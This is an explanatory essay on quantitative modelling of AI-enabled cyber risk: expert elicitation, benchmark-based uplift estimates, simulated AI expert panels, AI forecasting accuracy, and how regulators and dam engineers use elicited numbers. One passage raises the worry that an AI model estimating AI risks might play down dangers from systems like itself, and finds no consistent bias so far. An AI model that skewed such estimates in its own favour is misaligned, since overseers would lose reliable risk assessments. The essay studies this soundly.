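*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* starts with the choice of scenarios. Each scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack, and the researchers' lists for cyberattacks allow 560 combinations. They removed implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded military targets, and favoured attacks that have been common in the past. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the method to the nine scenarios that remained. This selection neglects attacks that only AI would make possible, which the researchers think is acceptable when looking 12 months ahead.

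Next, they break each scenario into steps that an expert could estimate. More steps are not always better. An expert who estimates how often attackers get into a company's network can draw on experience of every method they use, including methods nobody has listed. That experience is less useful if the question covers only one method, and two experts may imagine different versions of that method.

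The third step is to estimate the baseline, which is the risk when attackers get no significant help from AI. The researchers use past cases and statistics, and a cybersecurity expert reviews their figures. The data are often poor, because attackers publish little and victims may keep quiet to protect their reputations. To test the review, the researchers falsified three of the 12 probabilities in one scenario, along with the reasons for them, and warned the reviewer that some figures might be false. The reviewer objected to all three, but called two of them only a little high. One of those two had been raised from 50% to 85%, and the reviewer suggested 60%. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single reviewer who knew to look for errors.

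In the fourth step, the researchers choose key risk indicators, which are measurable signs of what an AI model can do. They use two benchmarks: Cybench, which has 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people for finding them. They rank the tasks by difficulty and select five from each benchmark.

A panel then estimates the uplift, or how much AI changes each factor in the risk model. Panellists imagine an AI model that can reliably solve one of the five tasks and anything easier, but usually fails at anything harder. They estimate each factor for attackers with full access to that model, then repeat this for the other four tasks. They follow the IDEA protocol, giving private estimates before and after a discussion.

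These questions are about hypothetical AI models, so the answers remain usable when a company releases a better model. An analyst finds the hardest task the new model can solve and looks up the panel's estimates for that task. This stops working once models can solve all the tasks.

#### Turning the answers into a distribution

In the last step, the researchers fit a curve to each panellist's answers. For probabilities they use the Beta distribution, a flexible curve that always stays between 0% and 100%. Two numbers, α and β, determine its shape:

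most likely value = (α − 1) / (α + β − 2)

mean = α / (α + β)

A panellist might give a best guess of 30% and a 90% range of about 14% to 56%. A Beta distribution with α = 4 and β = 8 fits these answers. Its most likely value is 30%, but its mean is 33% because the range extends further above the best guess than below it. The relative difference grows when a model multiplies the probabilities of several steps. For four independent steps with these same answers, multiplying the best guesses gives 0.8%, while multiplying the means gives 1.2%.

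Quantities such as the number of attempts have no natural upper limit, so the researchers use a related curve called the PERT distribution. It has a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b, and its mean is (a + 4m + b)/6. For example, if the most likely value is 6 attempts a year and the fitted limits are 2 and 40, the mean is 11.

A computer then combines the curves by Monte Carlo simulation, repeating a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. In each run, it picks one panellist, draws a value for every factor from that person's curves, and calculates the damage. Using one person's answers at a time avoids the distortion caused by averaging each step across the panel before multiplying. Together, the runs give the probability, based on the panel's answers, that expected yearly damage exceeds a given amount.

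The curves show only how unsure panellists are about averages and leave out how much attacks differ from one another, so the researchers warn that the method probably underestimates risks where a few enormous attacks cause much of the damage.

### The pilot: one step, five exercises

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried the approach on a single step before building full risk models. They asked a panel how likely a criminal group was to succeed in creating malware for an attack on a large company if it had an AI model that could solve Cybench exercises up to a certain difficulty. They told the panel that the chance without AI was 25%, which professional forecasters had estimated in another study.

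The researchers invited 20 experts, of whom 11 accepted. Two of these couldn't attend and two left after an hour. The other seven answered every question, but the researchers excluded some answers from two of them, who had misunderstood the questions. The published data therefore contain seven people's estimates for the two easiest exercises and five people's for the rest. One named participant was also a co-author of the paper.

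The workshop took two hours, with 15 minutes for each exercise. Participants had seven and a half minutes to read about the exercise and make an estimate, five to discuss it, and two and a half to revise their estimate. The table shows averages and ranges calculated from the published estimates.

| Fastest human team's time on the exercise | Mean before discussion | Mean after discussion | Range after discussion |
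|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 35% | 28% | 25.5–30% |
| 42 minutes | 36% | 36% | 27–45% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 36% | 35% | 30–45% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 44% | 48% | 33–60% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 57% | 58% | 38–75% |

Discussion had its largest effect on the first exercise, where one person's estimate fell from 75% to 30% but the median stayed at 28%. On the other exercises, the mean moved by at most four points.

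The panel held its discussions in two separate groups, whose final estimates differed widely. For the hardest exercise, the three remaining members of one group gave final estimates of 70%, 70% and 75%, and the two remaining members of the other both gave 38%. The mean, 58%, is at least 12 percentage points from every estimate. Murray and colleagues conclude that an AI model that had mastered Cybench would raise the chance of success to 40–65%, but all five final estimates for the hardest exercise fall outside that range.

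The first group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so an AI model that could solve such hard problems would help them a lot. The second group thought that tidy, isolated exercises reveal little about real operations, where many problems are connected, and that few criminals know how to use AI models well. Discussion may have strengthened these views, but it probably didn't create the whole gap. Even before the first discussion, everyone in the first group had given a higher estimate than two of the three people in the second.

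This disagreement is arguably the pilot's most useful result. Both groups were told exactly what the AI model could do in the test, but they disagreed about what that meant outside it. A single rating of the whole risk from 1 to 5 would have shown only that some experts were more worried than others. Adding more exercises to the benchmark wouldn't resolve the disagreement. Murray and colleagues recommend uplift studies, which compare how well people do a realistic task with and without AI.

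The estimates may also be too high for the harder exercises. Panellists saw the exercises in order of difficulty, and some said they felt inclined to raise their estimate each time. Others asked how well defended the company was and how long the criminals had, which the scenario didn't specify.

### Fifty estimates each

For the follow-up, SaferAI's researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The panellists estimated the uplift for one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small companies. The scenario had ten factors, each with five levels of AI capability, so every panellist had to make 50 estimates. The IDEA protocol's questions have four parts, so each person had to give 200 figures in each of two rounds, plus written reasons.

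A single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and cybersecurity. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) notes that such experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. To reduce the work, the researchers didn't ask about steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI. This was sensible, because raising that chance from 85% to 100% would increase the final result by only 18%. For the other eight scenarios, they replaced the human panel with AI models simulating experts.

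Some answers may be slips caused by fatigue, though the study didn't test for this. One panellist gave a figure only a third as large as the baseline, apparently having overlooked it. Another gave the same estimate for all five tasks linked to one factor, which implies that the AI model's capability made no difference, though this panellist may have meant that.

The researchers also checked whether panellists gave wider ranges when their best guess was far from the group's average, as they might if they recognised that their peers disagreed. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 for one panellist to 0.8 for another. Equally wide ranges from these two panellists may therefore mean different things, although the simulation treats them alike.

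Panellists disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100% and a quantity has no such limit. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the tasks became harder. In the simulation, a few very high results pulled up the mean damage, so at least three-quarters of the runs were below it. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

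### How errors multiply

A small error in each step can become a large one in the result. If an attack has four steps and each really has a 50% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds 6.25% of the time. If the panel overstates each step by a fifth, at 60%, the result is 13%. The error has grown from 20% to more than 100%, because

1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 2.07

With ten factors, the same bias would make the result 6.2 times too high.

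Errors in different directions partly cancel out. If each of the four estimates is wrong by a factor of 1.2, but is as likely to be too low as too high, the typical error in the result is a factor of about 1.4. With ten estimates, it is about 1.8. Splitting a risk into steps is therefore fairly safe when panellists' mistakes at different steps are unrelated, and much less safe when they repeat the same mistake. A panel that overestimates how useful AI is to criminals will probably do so at every step.

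### When one step depends on another

Even correct estimates for every step can give a badly wrong result if the steps are related. In a simple case, half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each of four steps 90% of the time, while the other half are unskilled and succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate at each step, across all attackers, is 50%. Treating the steps as independent gives 6.25% for the whole attack, but the right answer is

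0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.1⁴ = 33%

Success at the first step is evidence that the attacker is skilled, which makes success at the later steps more likely. Treating the steps as independent therefore understates the chance that the whole attack succeeds. For alternative routes, assuming independence can overstate the chance of success. If two routes each work half the time, independence implies a 75% chance that at least one works, but the chance is only 50% if the same defence stops both or neither.

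SaferAI's researchers partly address this by asking for the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded. In the example, the right answers are 50%, 82%, 89% and 90%, which multiply to 33%. But panellists have to picture only the attackers who got that far, which is harder than picturing a typical attacker. The researchers also acknowledge that they don't model the link between the number of attackers and the chance of success, although easier attacks would presumably attract more people.

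According to Jackson and colleagues' report on the risk-modelling workshop, most current risk models assume that their parameters are independent, which is "rarely justified". For example, an AI model that helps with one step of an attack will probably help with others. But the number of possible links between parameters grows quickly, from ten pairs with five parameters to 45 with ten. Asking a panel about every pair would add to a workload that is already hard to manage, and the extra estimates would be uncertain too.

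### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows show which variables directly influence which others, with a table of probabilities for each variable. The example above would have an arrow from "attacker's skill" to each of the four steps. Panellists would estimate how common skilled attackers are and how often skilled and unskilled attackers succeed at each step, and the other probabilities would follow from these estimates. People can also use the network to infer causes from effects. If someone observes that the first step succeeded, the chance that the attacker is skilled rises from 50% to 90%.

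SaferAI also represents its risk models as Bayesian networks, but simple ones, each built around a particular attack. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes networks for assessing whether an AI model has made a kind of threat intolerable. These can include defences as well as attackers' abilities, and can incorporate test results, incident reports and expert estimates as each becomes available. The paper illustrates the idea with AI-assisted phishing but doesn't propose a definitive threshold.

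Networks like these need many numbers. If a step depends on three yes-or-no conditions, its table needs eight probabilities, one for each combination. With ten conditions, it needs 1,024. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so they have difficulty representing attackers and defenders who respond to each other. With a panel of nine people and limited time, a more realistic network could easily be less accurate than a simpler one.

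### What sensitivity analysis can reveal

Sensitivity analysis means changing the inputs to see how much the result changes. In a model that only multiplies its inputs, doubling any one of them doubles the result, so the inputs with the widest uncertainty add the most uncertainty to the result. If the number of attempts could be anywhere from 5 to 50 a year but the chance of success is between 4% and 6%, counting attempts more accurately would improve the estimate far more than another expert workshop on the chance of success.

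A related method, Shapley attribution, divides an increase in risk among its causes. In the invented example at the start of this section, it attributes 40% of the increase to the higher chance of success, 27% to more attempts, 22% to more attackers and 11% to greater damage. These shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add up. Across SaferAI's nine scenarios, no factor was consistently the main cause, though most of those estimates came from simulated experts. Uncertainty was also spread fairly evenly among the factors, so the researchers could not make the results precise by improving a single estimate.

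Workshop participants saw such checks as a partial substitute for comparing a model with real events. If the ranking of the factors stays the same when different experts supply the numbers, the model is at least stable. But sensitivity analysis only tests what is in the model, so it can't show that the researchers left out a step or that every panellist's range misses the true value.

### Compared with rating the whole risk

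Saeri and colleagues' panel covered 24 risks, with at least 34 people rating each. SaferAI's human panel had nine people and covered one kind of cyberattack. Its estimates are much more specific, but one unusual panellist accounts for a ninth of the simulation runs.

The main advantage of splitting a risk into steps is that people can check each step separately, which they can't do with a severity rating such as 3.49. One of SaferAI's risk models predicts that criminal groups will carry out substantially more ransomware attacks once AI models master BountyBench. The researchers think security companies would notice an increase that large. If it doesn't appear, the researchers can revise that estimate and keep the others. The evidence may still be hard to interpret, because AI models keep improving while attackers and defenders change their methods.

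Estimates for individual steps are also easier to update. If companies adopt a better defence against one step, a few experts can re-estimate that step without reconsidering the entire risk. Workshop participants suggested recording the assumptions behind each number and revising them when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI model, rather than only on a fixed schedule.

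The main drawback is that nine scenarios cover only some of the ways AI could increase cybercrime. Workshop participants thought that totals from many current methods may therefore be lower bounds. If a government's limit is 10 billion dollars a year and the scenarios add up to 12 billion, the limit has probably been passed, provided the estimates are sound. But a total of 5 billion wouldn't show that the whole risk is below the limit. SaferAI's models also leave out how defenders might respond, which could make the estimates too high.

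SaferAI's researchers don't claim that their method works for diffuse harms, such as discrimination or disruption of the labour market, which have no clear sequence of steps from an attacker to a victim. A panel that rates whole risks can at least include these harms. Its members can also consider routes to harm that nobody has listed, although readers won't know which ones they considered.

### Why compare several models?

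The workshop's participants largely agreed that the field should use several risk models rather than look for a single best one. Different decisions need different models. A regulator checking whether a risk has passed a limit needs a precise estimate near that limit, while a company choosing between safeguards needs to know which steps each safeguard affects. Jackson and Murray, who led the work on the two approaches compared here, both helped write the workshop paper, so it is not an independent assessment of either approach.

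Comparing models also shows which conclusions depend on how the models were built. One model might put yearly damage at 400 million dollars, falling to 200 million with safeguard A and 300 million with safeguard B. Another might put it at 40 million, falling to 25 million with A and 33 million with B. The estimates of damage without safeguards differ tenfold, but A reduces damage more than B in both models. That agreement is more convincing if different people supplied the numbers for each model, since two models that use numbers from the same nine experts may contain the same mistake. It also doesn't settle whether A is worth buying. If A costs 50 million dollars a year, it saves more than it costs in the first model but not in the second.

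## AI models in place of human panellists

SaferAI's nine risk models need thousands of estimates, and human experts supplied them for only one of the models. For the other eight, the researchers used simulated panels, in which multiple runs of AI models, often assigned expert roles, answer in place of people.

Human panels are slow, and people with the right knowledge are scarce. According to *Scalable Delphi*, a three-round Delphi typically takes three to four months, and a well-known risk assessment of five US nuclear plants took several hundred experts more than a year. The paper's researchers later put SaferAI's ransomware questions to five simulated experts running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which took 11 minutes and cost about 11 dollars.

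A simulated panel is also easy to rerun. If a company releases a better AI model, or someone disputes an assumption, the organisers can change only the relevant item in the briefing and see how far the estimates move. Human panellists would have to meet again, and they would remember their earlier answers.

### How *Scalable Delphi* works

The method follows the classic Delphi, but AI models do all the work after the organisers have written the question and the evidence pack. Five runs of the same model each receive the pack and a different role. For cyberattacks, the roles are a network defender with ten years' experience, an analyst who takes malware apart, an AI security researcher, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each run gives an estimate, a plausible range and written reasons without seeing the others' answers.

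Another run acts as mediator and writes the anonymous summary. The panellists then revise or confirm their estimates, and the organisers take the mean or median.

Nobody can observe the true chance that a criminal group with a given AI model will succeed, so the researchers looked for properties that any reliable method should have. They rule out any method that fails either of the first two tests below, and treat agreement with human experts only as supporting evidence.

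#### Calibration on known scores

The researchers took published scores of AI agents (models that can use tools and act on their own) on three hacking benchmarks. They hid one score at a time and asked a simulated panel to estimate it from the remaining scores and descriptions of the agents. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Guessing the average of the other agents |
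|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 5.7 | 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 4.5 | 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 5.6 | 4.9 | 16.7 |

Estimated and true scores had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98. Memory doesn't seem to explain this, because the models' errors were 2.7 to 4.2 times as large when the researchers asked them to recall Cybench scores without any context.

These are good results on a fairly easy task. On Cybench, the panel could see how 19 other agents had done and only had to place one more among them. On CyberGym, the estimates were least accurate where the hidden agent had beaten all the others and the panel had to go beyond the scores it could see. Questions about catastrophes are more like that case. The panellists' ranges were also too narrow to use as confidence intervals, since they contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The test used a single round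 of estimates, so it provides no evidence that the mediator and the revisions help.

#### Response to evidence

Next, the researchers removed the names and descriptions of the agents and benchmarks, leaving only numbers. The estimates' correlation with the true scores fell from 0.97 to −0.22 on Cybench and from 0.92 to −0.40 on CyberGym. Uninformed guessing would produce negative correlations here, because such guesses tend to fall near the average of the remaining scores, which is lower when the hidden score is high.

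The panel therefore uses evidence, mostly the agents' identities. It is harder to test whether the panel gives new evidence the right weight. The researchers also repeated a 2019 study in which Jonathan Bamber and colleagues asked 22 experts how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. Adding measurements made after 2018 lowered GPT-5.1's median estimates by 11% to 28%, but the researchers don't claim this was the right amount.

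#### Agreement with human panels

In the third test, simulated panels answered the questions from Murray and colleagues' pilot, in which two groups of experts estimated how much AI would help criminals create malware. The two human groups' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of the higher-estimating group by 5.0 points, and Opus 4.1's by 12.8.

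GPT-5.1 was thus closer to one human group than the two groups were to each other, but it must have differed from the other group by at least 11.6 points (16.6 − 5.0). In earlier tests, the estimates from SaferAI's simulated experts were apparently closer to those of the more conservative humans instead. When experts disagree this much, almost any sensible estimate will match some expert's.

On SaferAI's ransomware questions, GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 were both close to the human medians for probabilities but not always for quantities. Without AI, the scenario had ten criminal groups. With the most capable AI model, the human median rose to 30, GPT-5.1's to 27 and Opus 4.1's to 175. The two models listed similar obstacles for criminals, such as law enforcement, so their written reasons don't explain the gap.

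The sea-level estimates also diverged. For 2050 under high warming, both models' medians were about half the human figure of 120 millimetres. For 2300, the two models' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6.

### What SaferAI's simulated experts returned

SaferAI had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five expert roles. They used a single round because a second had not noticeably improved the estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* compares the results with the human panel's for the one scenario that both estimated. Probabilities were within 6% of the human figures on average and always within 15%. Quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower.

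Differences of that size multiply. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack were each 70% lower, the total damage would be 97% lower. This helps explain why the humans' estimates of added risk were sometimes more than ten times the models' estimates, but it doesn't show which panel was right.

The simulated experts also disagreed among themselves less than the humans did. They sometimes estimated that an AI model able to solve a harder task would help criminals less than one limited to easier tasks. Those estimates make little sense unless the researchers ranked the tasks wrongly, because the instructions said that the more capable model could do everything the other could.

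In two scenarios, the simulated estimates implied that the AI models of 2025 reduce the expected damage. This was partly because of the simulated experts' view that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, and partly because of the shape of their ranges. Suppose a baseline has a lowest value of 0, a most likely value of 2 and a highest value of 40. By the PERT formula, its mean is (0 + 4 × 2 + 40)/6, or 8. A simulated expert who thinks AI helps attackers a little might answer 1, 2.2 and 4, which gives a mean of 2.3. The most likely value has gone up, but the mean has fallen by 71% because the highest value has dropped from 40 to 4.

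A cybersecurity expert reviewed all the simulated estimates for implausible values. A reviewer looking at best guesses could easily miss this kind of error.

### How good are AI forecasters?

AI models have recently become very good at forecasting events whose outcomes can be checked. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores forecasts on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025 the best AI model had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). By July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and similar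 websites.

The superforecasters last answered in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation. The market questions are also a problem because entrants receive the current market price with each one and could do fairly well by copying it, as Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line*. By August 2026, 442 of the 527 forecasters tested had scored worse than that price, and none had reliably beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Their near-tie may therefore be weak evidence of who is better at judging events without a market to consult.

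Metaculus compares AI systems with people who are still answering forecasting questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question in the summer of 2026. The difference was far from statistically significant, and was down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

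*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that an AI system led the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and bots, in August 2026, and that AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with one of the companies involved, but a year earlier he had written that AI couldn't compete with the best humans.

#### From public questions to rare harms

A simulated panel is probably now as good as a panel of superforecasters on questions like those in the contests. This may not hold for questions about catastrophic harm, which differ from the contest questions in important ways.

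*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts for the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gain several hypothetical abilities. About 250 years would have to pass without such an epidemic before the record favoured an estimate of 0.3% over one of 1.5% by 20 to 1. An AI model could therefore rank first in every short-range forecasting contest and still be wrong about this risk by a factor of five without anyone noticing.

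The estimate of 1.5% is also conditional, so it can't be scored if AI models don't gain those abilities. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI now equals or beats the best humans on traditional questions, and lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. He thinks researchers need to learn how accuracy declines as questions become less traditional.

AI systems also have less information to draw on when they forecast a type of attack that has never happened. They can look up past share prices or read the morning's news about an election, but a new type of attack has no past data to extrapolate from and no market price, so searching faster doesn't help much.

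All this also applies to human superforecasters. In the 2022 tournament, people's short-range accuracy was almost unrelated to their views on long-range risks. The contests therefore give organisers similarly little reason to trust AI forecasters and generalist humans on rare harms.

### Simulated stakeholders

Some researchers use AI models to represent the people a product affects. In *Who Sees the Risk?*, Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025) from IBM Research and the University of Copenhagen considered three imaginary AI systems, one to decide whether patients need surgery, one to drive cars and one to block suspicious bank transactions. They asked GPT-4o to list the stakeholders for each, such as surgeons, patients and family members.

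They then gave an AI risk-assessment tool a short description of the system that mentioned one stakeholder, such as "surgeons using" the diagnosis tool. They reworded each description in six ways and counted a risk for a stakeholder only if it came up in every version that produced any risks. They recorded a conflict if any two stakeholders differed over a risk. The conflict rate was 66% for fraud detection, 56% for self-driving cars and 21% for medical diagnosis.

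These rates are very limited evidence about real disagreements, because no surgeon or patient took part and the strict rule can create conflicts by chance. Suppose nine stakeholders have identical views, and each of the six wordings has a 90% chance of producing a certain risk. Each stakeholder then keeps the risk only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). The chance that all nine end up with the same answer is less than 1%, so the study would almost certainly record a conflict even though the stakeholders agree.

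The low rate for medical diagnosis is also hard to interpret, because most stakeholders rejected most risks under this rule, and much of the agreement may come from risks that every stakeholder rejected. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that invented stakeholders may miss the complexity of real situations, and suggest adding feedback from real stakeholders.

#### Agents that brainstorm

Using simulated stakeholders is easier to defend when they only suggest risks. Zhou and colleagues built a system that starts with a few roles, such as developer and regulator, each played by an AI agent. It asks each agent who else the product affects. The system links the roles in a network, and the agents pass ideas along the links. It then ranks the risks, favouring those from roles that connect otherwise separate groups.

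For companion chatbots, the researchers compared the risks the system generated with the 244 from the human workshops and with those from simpler AI methods. On a five-point scale, the system's risks scored about 1.1 points higher for novelty than those from a single AI model, and they were no less plausible or severe.

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the AI system's list helps people think of risks. Forty young chatbot users worked in 11 teams, some starting from the practitioners' risks and others from the AI system's. The teams with the AI list came up with more risks overall, particularly systemic ones. This is a better use of simulation than the conflict rates, because the users could easily reject a silly suggestion. Zhou and colleagues present the tool as a complement to public participation and not a replacement for it.

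#### Does a role prompt add experience?

Telling an AI model to answer as a nurse doesn't give it experience of working on a ward, but it may prompt the model to use what nurses have written, which could be a lot. The question is how much the instruction changes the model's answers.

In *Scalable Delphi*, giving the models different roles changed their estimates little. On the ransomware questions, first-round estimates differed by 2.4 points between roles on the same model and by 4.8 points between models given the same role. After the mediator's summary, the difference between roles shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. On the malware questions, replacing all five expert roles with five identical superforecaster roles moved the estimates by only 2 to 3 points.

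GPT-5.1's panellists mentioned their role or background in 19% of their written explanations and Opus 4.1's in 10%, while the human experts never did. The role seems to have affected the models' writing more than their estimates.

AI models are likely to be worst at standing in for people who have written little. A model can probably imitate a software engineer, because engineers discuss their work online at length. It has much less to draw on for an elderly patient who has never posted anything, or for someone harmed last week in a way that nobody has described yet. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* reaches a similar conclusion about predicting how people respond to product changes. It finds that AI answers could replace human ones after calibration on past experiments, but only under assumptions that nobody can verify when a change is new, and that become less plausible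 the more novel the change is. Panel organisers face the same problem when they want to hear about unfamiliar harms.

### Objections and replies

#### Shared errors

Five runs of one AI model come from the same training data, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between their errors is 0.9, their average has a typical error of 0.96σ, by the formula for shared errors given earlier. Averaging 100 runs lowers this only to 0.95σ.

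Organisers can mix models from different companies, which should help because the choice of model made more difference than the choice of role. But different models can still share errors. In one ransomware question, the briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that the average payment among those who pay is 550,000 dollars. SaferAI wanted to know how AI would change the average payment, but the wording was ambiguous. Four of the five GPT-5.1 panellists and four of the five Opus 4.1 panellists multiplied the two figures and started from 165,000 dollars, while the human panel used 550,000.

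The feedback round made matters worse. The one Opus panellist with the intended reading had answered 575,000 dollars, but it cut this to 275,000, with the comment "Should moderate downward," after the mediator's summary described one estimate as notably higher than the rest.

The researchers found the cause by reading the models' reasoning. After they reworded the question, every panellist started within 6% of 550,000 dollars. Few human studies leave such a detailed record or allow such a quick correction, which is a fair argument for simulated panels. However, the gap between the human and simulated estimates drew attention to the problem. With only simulated panels, eight similar answers out of ten would have looked like a consensus.

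Human experts share errors with one another, as AI models do, so the two kinds of panel differ only in degree. Organisers can measure the difference by checking how often the panellists in each are wrong in the same direction on calibration questions.

#### AI models estimating risks from AI

SaferAI used an AI model to estimate how much damage criminals could do with an AI model. It also used AI to write the experts' profiles and to rank the BountyBench tasks by difficulty. If AI models produce wrong estimates of what solving a benchmark task implies about their abilities, the same error could enter at several steps, and a check by another AI model might miss it.

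People also worry that a model might play down the dangers of systems like itself. The existing comparisons don't show a consistent bias of this kind. On the same ransomware scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave lower estimates of quantities than the human panel, while Opus 4.1, from the same company, gave higher ones. This is some reassurance about bias, but it doesn't show that either model's estimates are accurate. Later models could still be biased, so organisers would have to repeat the comparison for each one.

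The human cybersecurity studies were published after the training data for GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 ended, so these models couldn't have copied the answers. Future models will probably be trained on those studies and on published simulated estimates. If so, their agreement with past panels will be weaker evidence, because they may be reproducing answers from their training data.

#### Legitimacy

Most of the guidance on responsible AI that Kallina and colleagues examined recommends shifting decision-making power towards affected people. An AI model simulating a patient can't hold that power, because it can't refuse to take part, complain that the organisers ignored it or vote against the minister who used its answers. A company that reports "stakeholder input" from an AI model may also find it easier to skip consulting real people.

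A possible reply is that many companies consult nobody affected, so a simulated patient might at least raise a problem the developers had missed. That supports using simulation early on to decide what to investigate and whom to invite, but not counting the simulated patient's answers as patients' views.

#### Mixed panels

Organisers can use both people and AI models. They could test a questionnaire on a simulated panel before any human sees it, which might have exposed the ambiguous ransom question for a few dollars. They could then run several AI models on every question and reserve the human experts for those on which the models disagree. *Scalable Delphi* recommends disagreement between models, and the spread of first-round answers, as better signs of uncertainty than the final spread. This approach would still miss questions on which all the models make the same mistake, so humans should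 also answer a random sample of the questions on which the models agree.

That sample could help correct the other estimates. Suppose human estimates are twice as high as simulated ones on ten questions. Doubling the simulated estimates on the other 90 would be reasonable only if the gap is similar there. In SaferAI's comparison, the gap was small for probabilities and large for quantities, so a single correction would have made one group of estimates worse.

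If people and AI models answer the same questions, the humans should give their first estimates before seeing the AI's, to avoid anchoring on them. The organisers should also report the two groups separately, because a combined average would depend on how many AI runs they included, and adding another 80 would cost almost nothing. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents forecasts from experts, an online community and three AI companies side by side, with the AI systems' reasons.

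## Which decisions the scores can support

Whether it comes from people or AI models, a panel score that is good enough for choosing which risk to study first may be far too weak to justify stopping a company from releasing a product. Existing rules give limited guidance because they mostly require companies to assess risks without specifying how.

### What the rules ask for

Companies can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The chapter covers "systemic" risks, large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. Companies may comply another way, but the European Commission can enforce the underlying duties from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

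For each systemic risk, a company that signs must gather background information, test the AI model, build a model of the risk, estimate the risk, and keep monitoring after release. A panel could help with the risk model and the estimate, but it couldn't replace the tests or the monitoring.

Companies must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level their models have reached. They may use surveys and aggregate forecasts, as long as they justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties. The Code calls for "state of the art" methods for estimating the size of a risk, but Jackson and colleagues point out that it doesn't define the term and that experts don't agree on which methods qualify. Each company also proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk and must justify them.

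*California SB 53* (2025) is mainly a transparency law. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. According to the Legislature's analysis of the bill, they must also describe their risk assessments when they release a new model, including whether outside parties took part and whether the model reached any risk thresholds. The law leaves the assessment method largely undefined, so a developer can use a panel if it describes the assessment.

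However, existing surveys may not measure the risks that California law defines as catastrophic. According to a California State Assembly analysis, these are "foreseeable and material" risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to at least $1 billion in damage. On the scale that Saeri and colleagues used, 60 deaths are only "substantial" harm and a loss of $1 billion is "severe". Their 21% estimate is for events that kill about 20,000 times as many people or cost 100 times as much.

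"Foreseeable and material" also doesn't specify a percentage. New York's RAISE Act, as proposed, required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A panel's estimate of 10% might help show that a harm is foreseeable, but few people would call that harm probable.

NIST's risk management framework is voluntary, sets no limit on risk, and allows both qualitative and quantitative methods. Saeri and colleagues cite it when saying that organisations have limited resources and must triage risks, which they can do with fairly rough ratings.

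### How dam engineers use elicited numbers

The US Bureau of Reclamation has used expert estimates in official decisions since the 1990s. It is responsible for 360 dams and dikes in the western United States whose failure could do serious harm, and it bases most of its estimates of their failure probabilities on specialists' judgement rather than failure records.

The Bureau of Reclamation's *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) describe the procedure. A team first writes an account of one way a dam could fail, such as water seeping through cracked rock and gradually washing out the soil above it. The team splits this account into events and estimates the chance of each, given that the earlier ones have happened. They usually start each estimate at 50%, or at the frequency of similar incidents, then list the factors that make the event more or less likely and adjust the figure. Separate staff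 estimate the chances of floods and earthquakes. A facilitator challenges unreasonable estimates and can stop the analysis if the team keeps misreading the evidence.

The team then writes a "dam safety case", an argument that reconciles the estimates with the dam's design, construction, condition and performance. The team must also discuss how likely new information is to change the conclusion. Whether an estimate falls above or below the guideline isn't enough on its own to decide if repairs are justified. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Peer Review Plan* (2021) also provided for formal peer review of the guidelines.

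This is why the bureau can work with rough numbers. Its engineers think an error of a factor of two or three should rarely change a decision, because the numbers are only part of the case. An AI company that published a panel's average without a supporting argument would need the average to be much more accurate.

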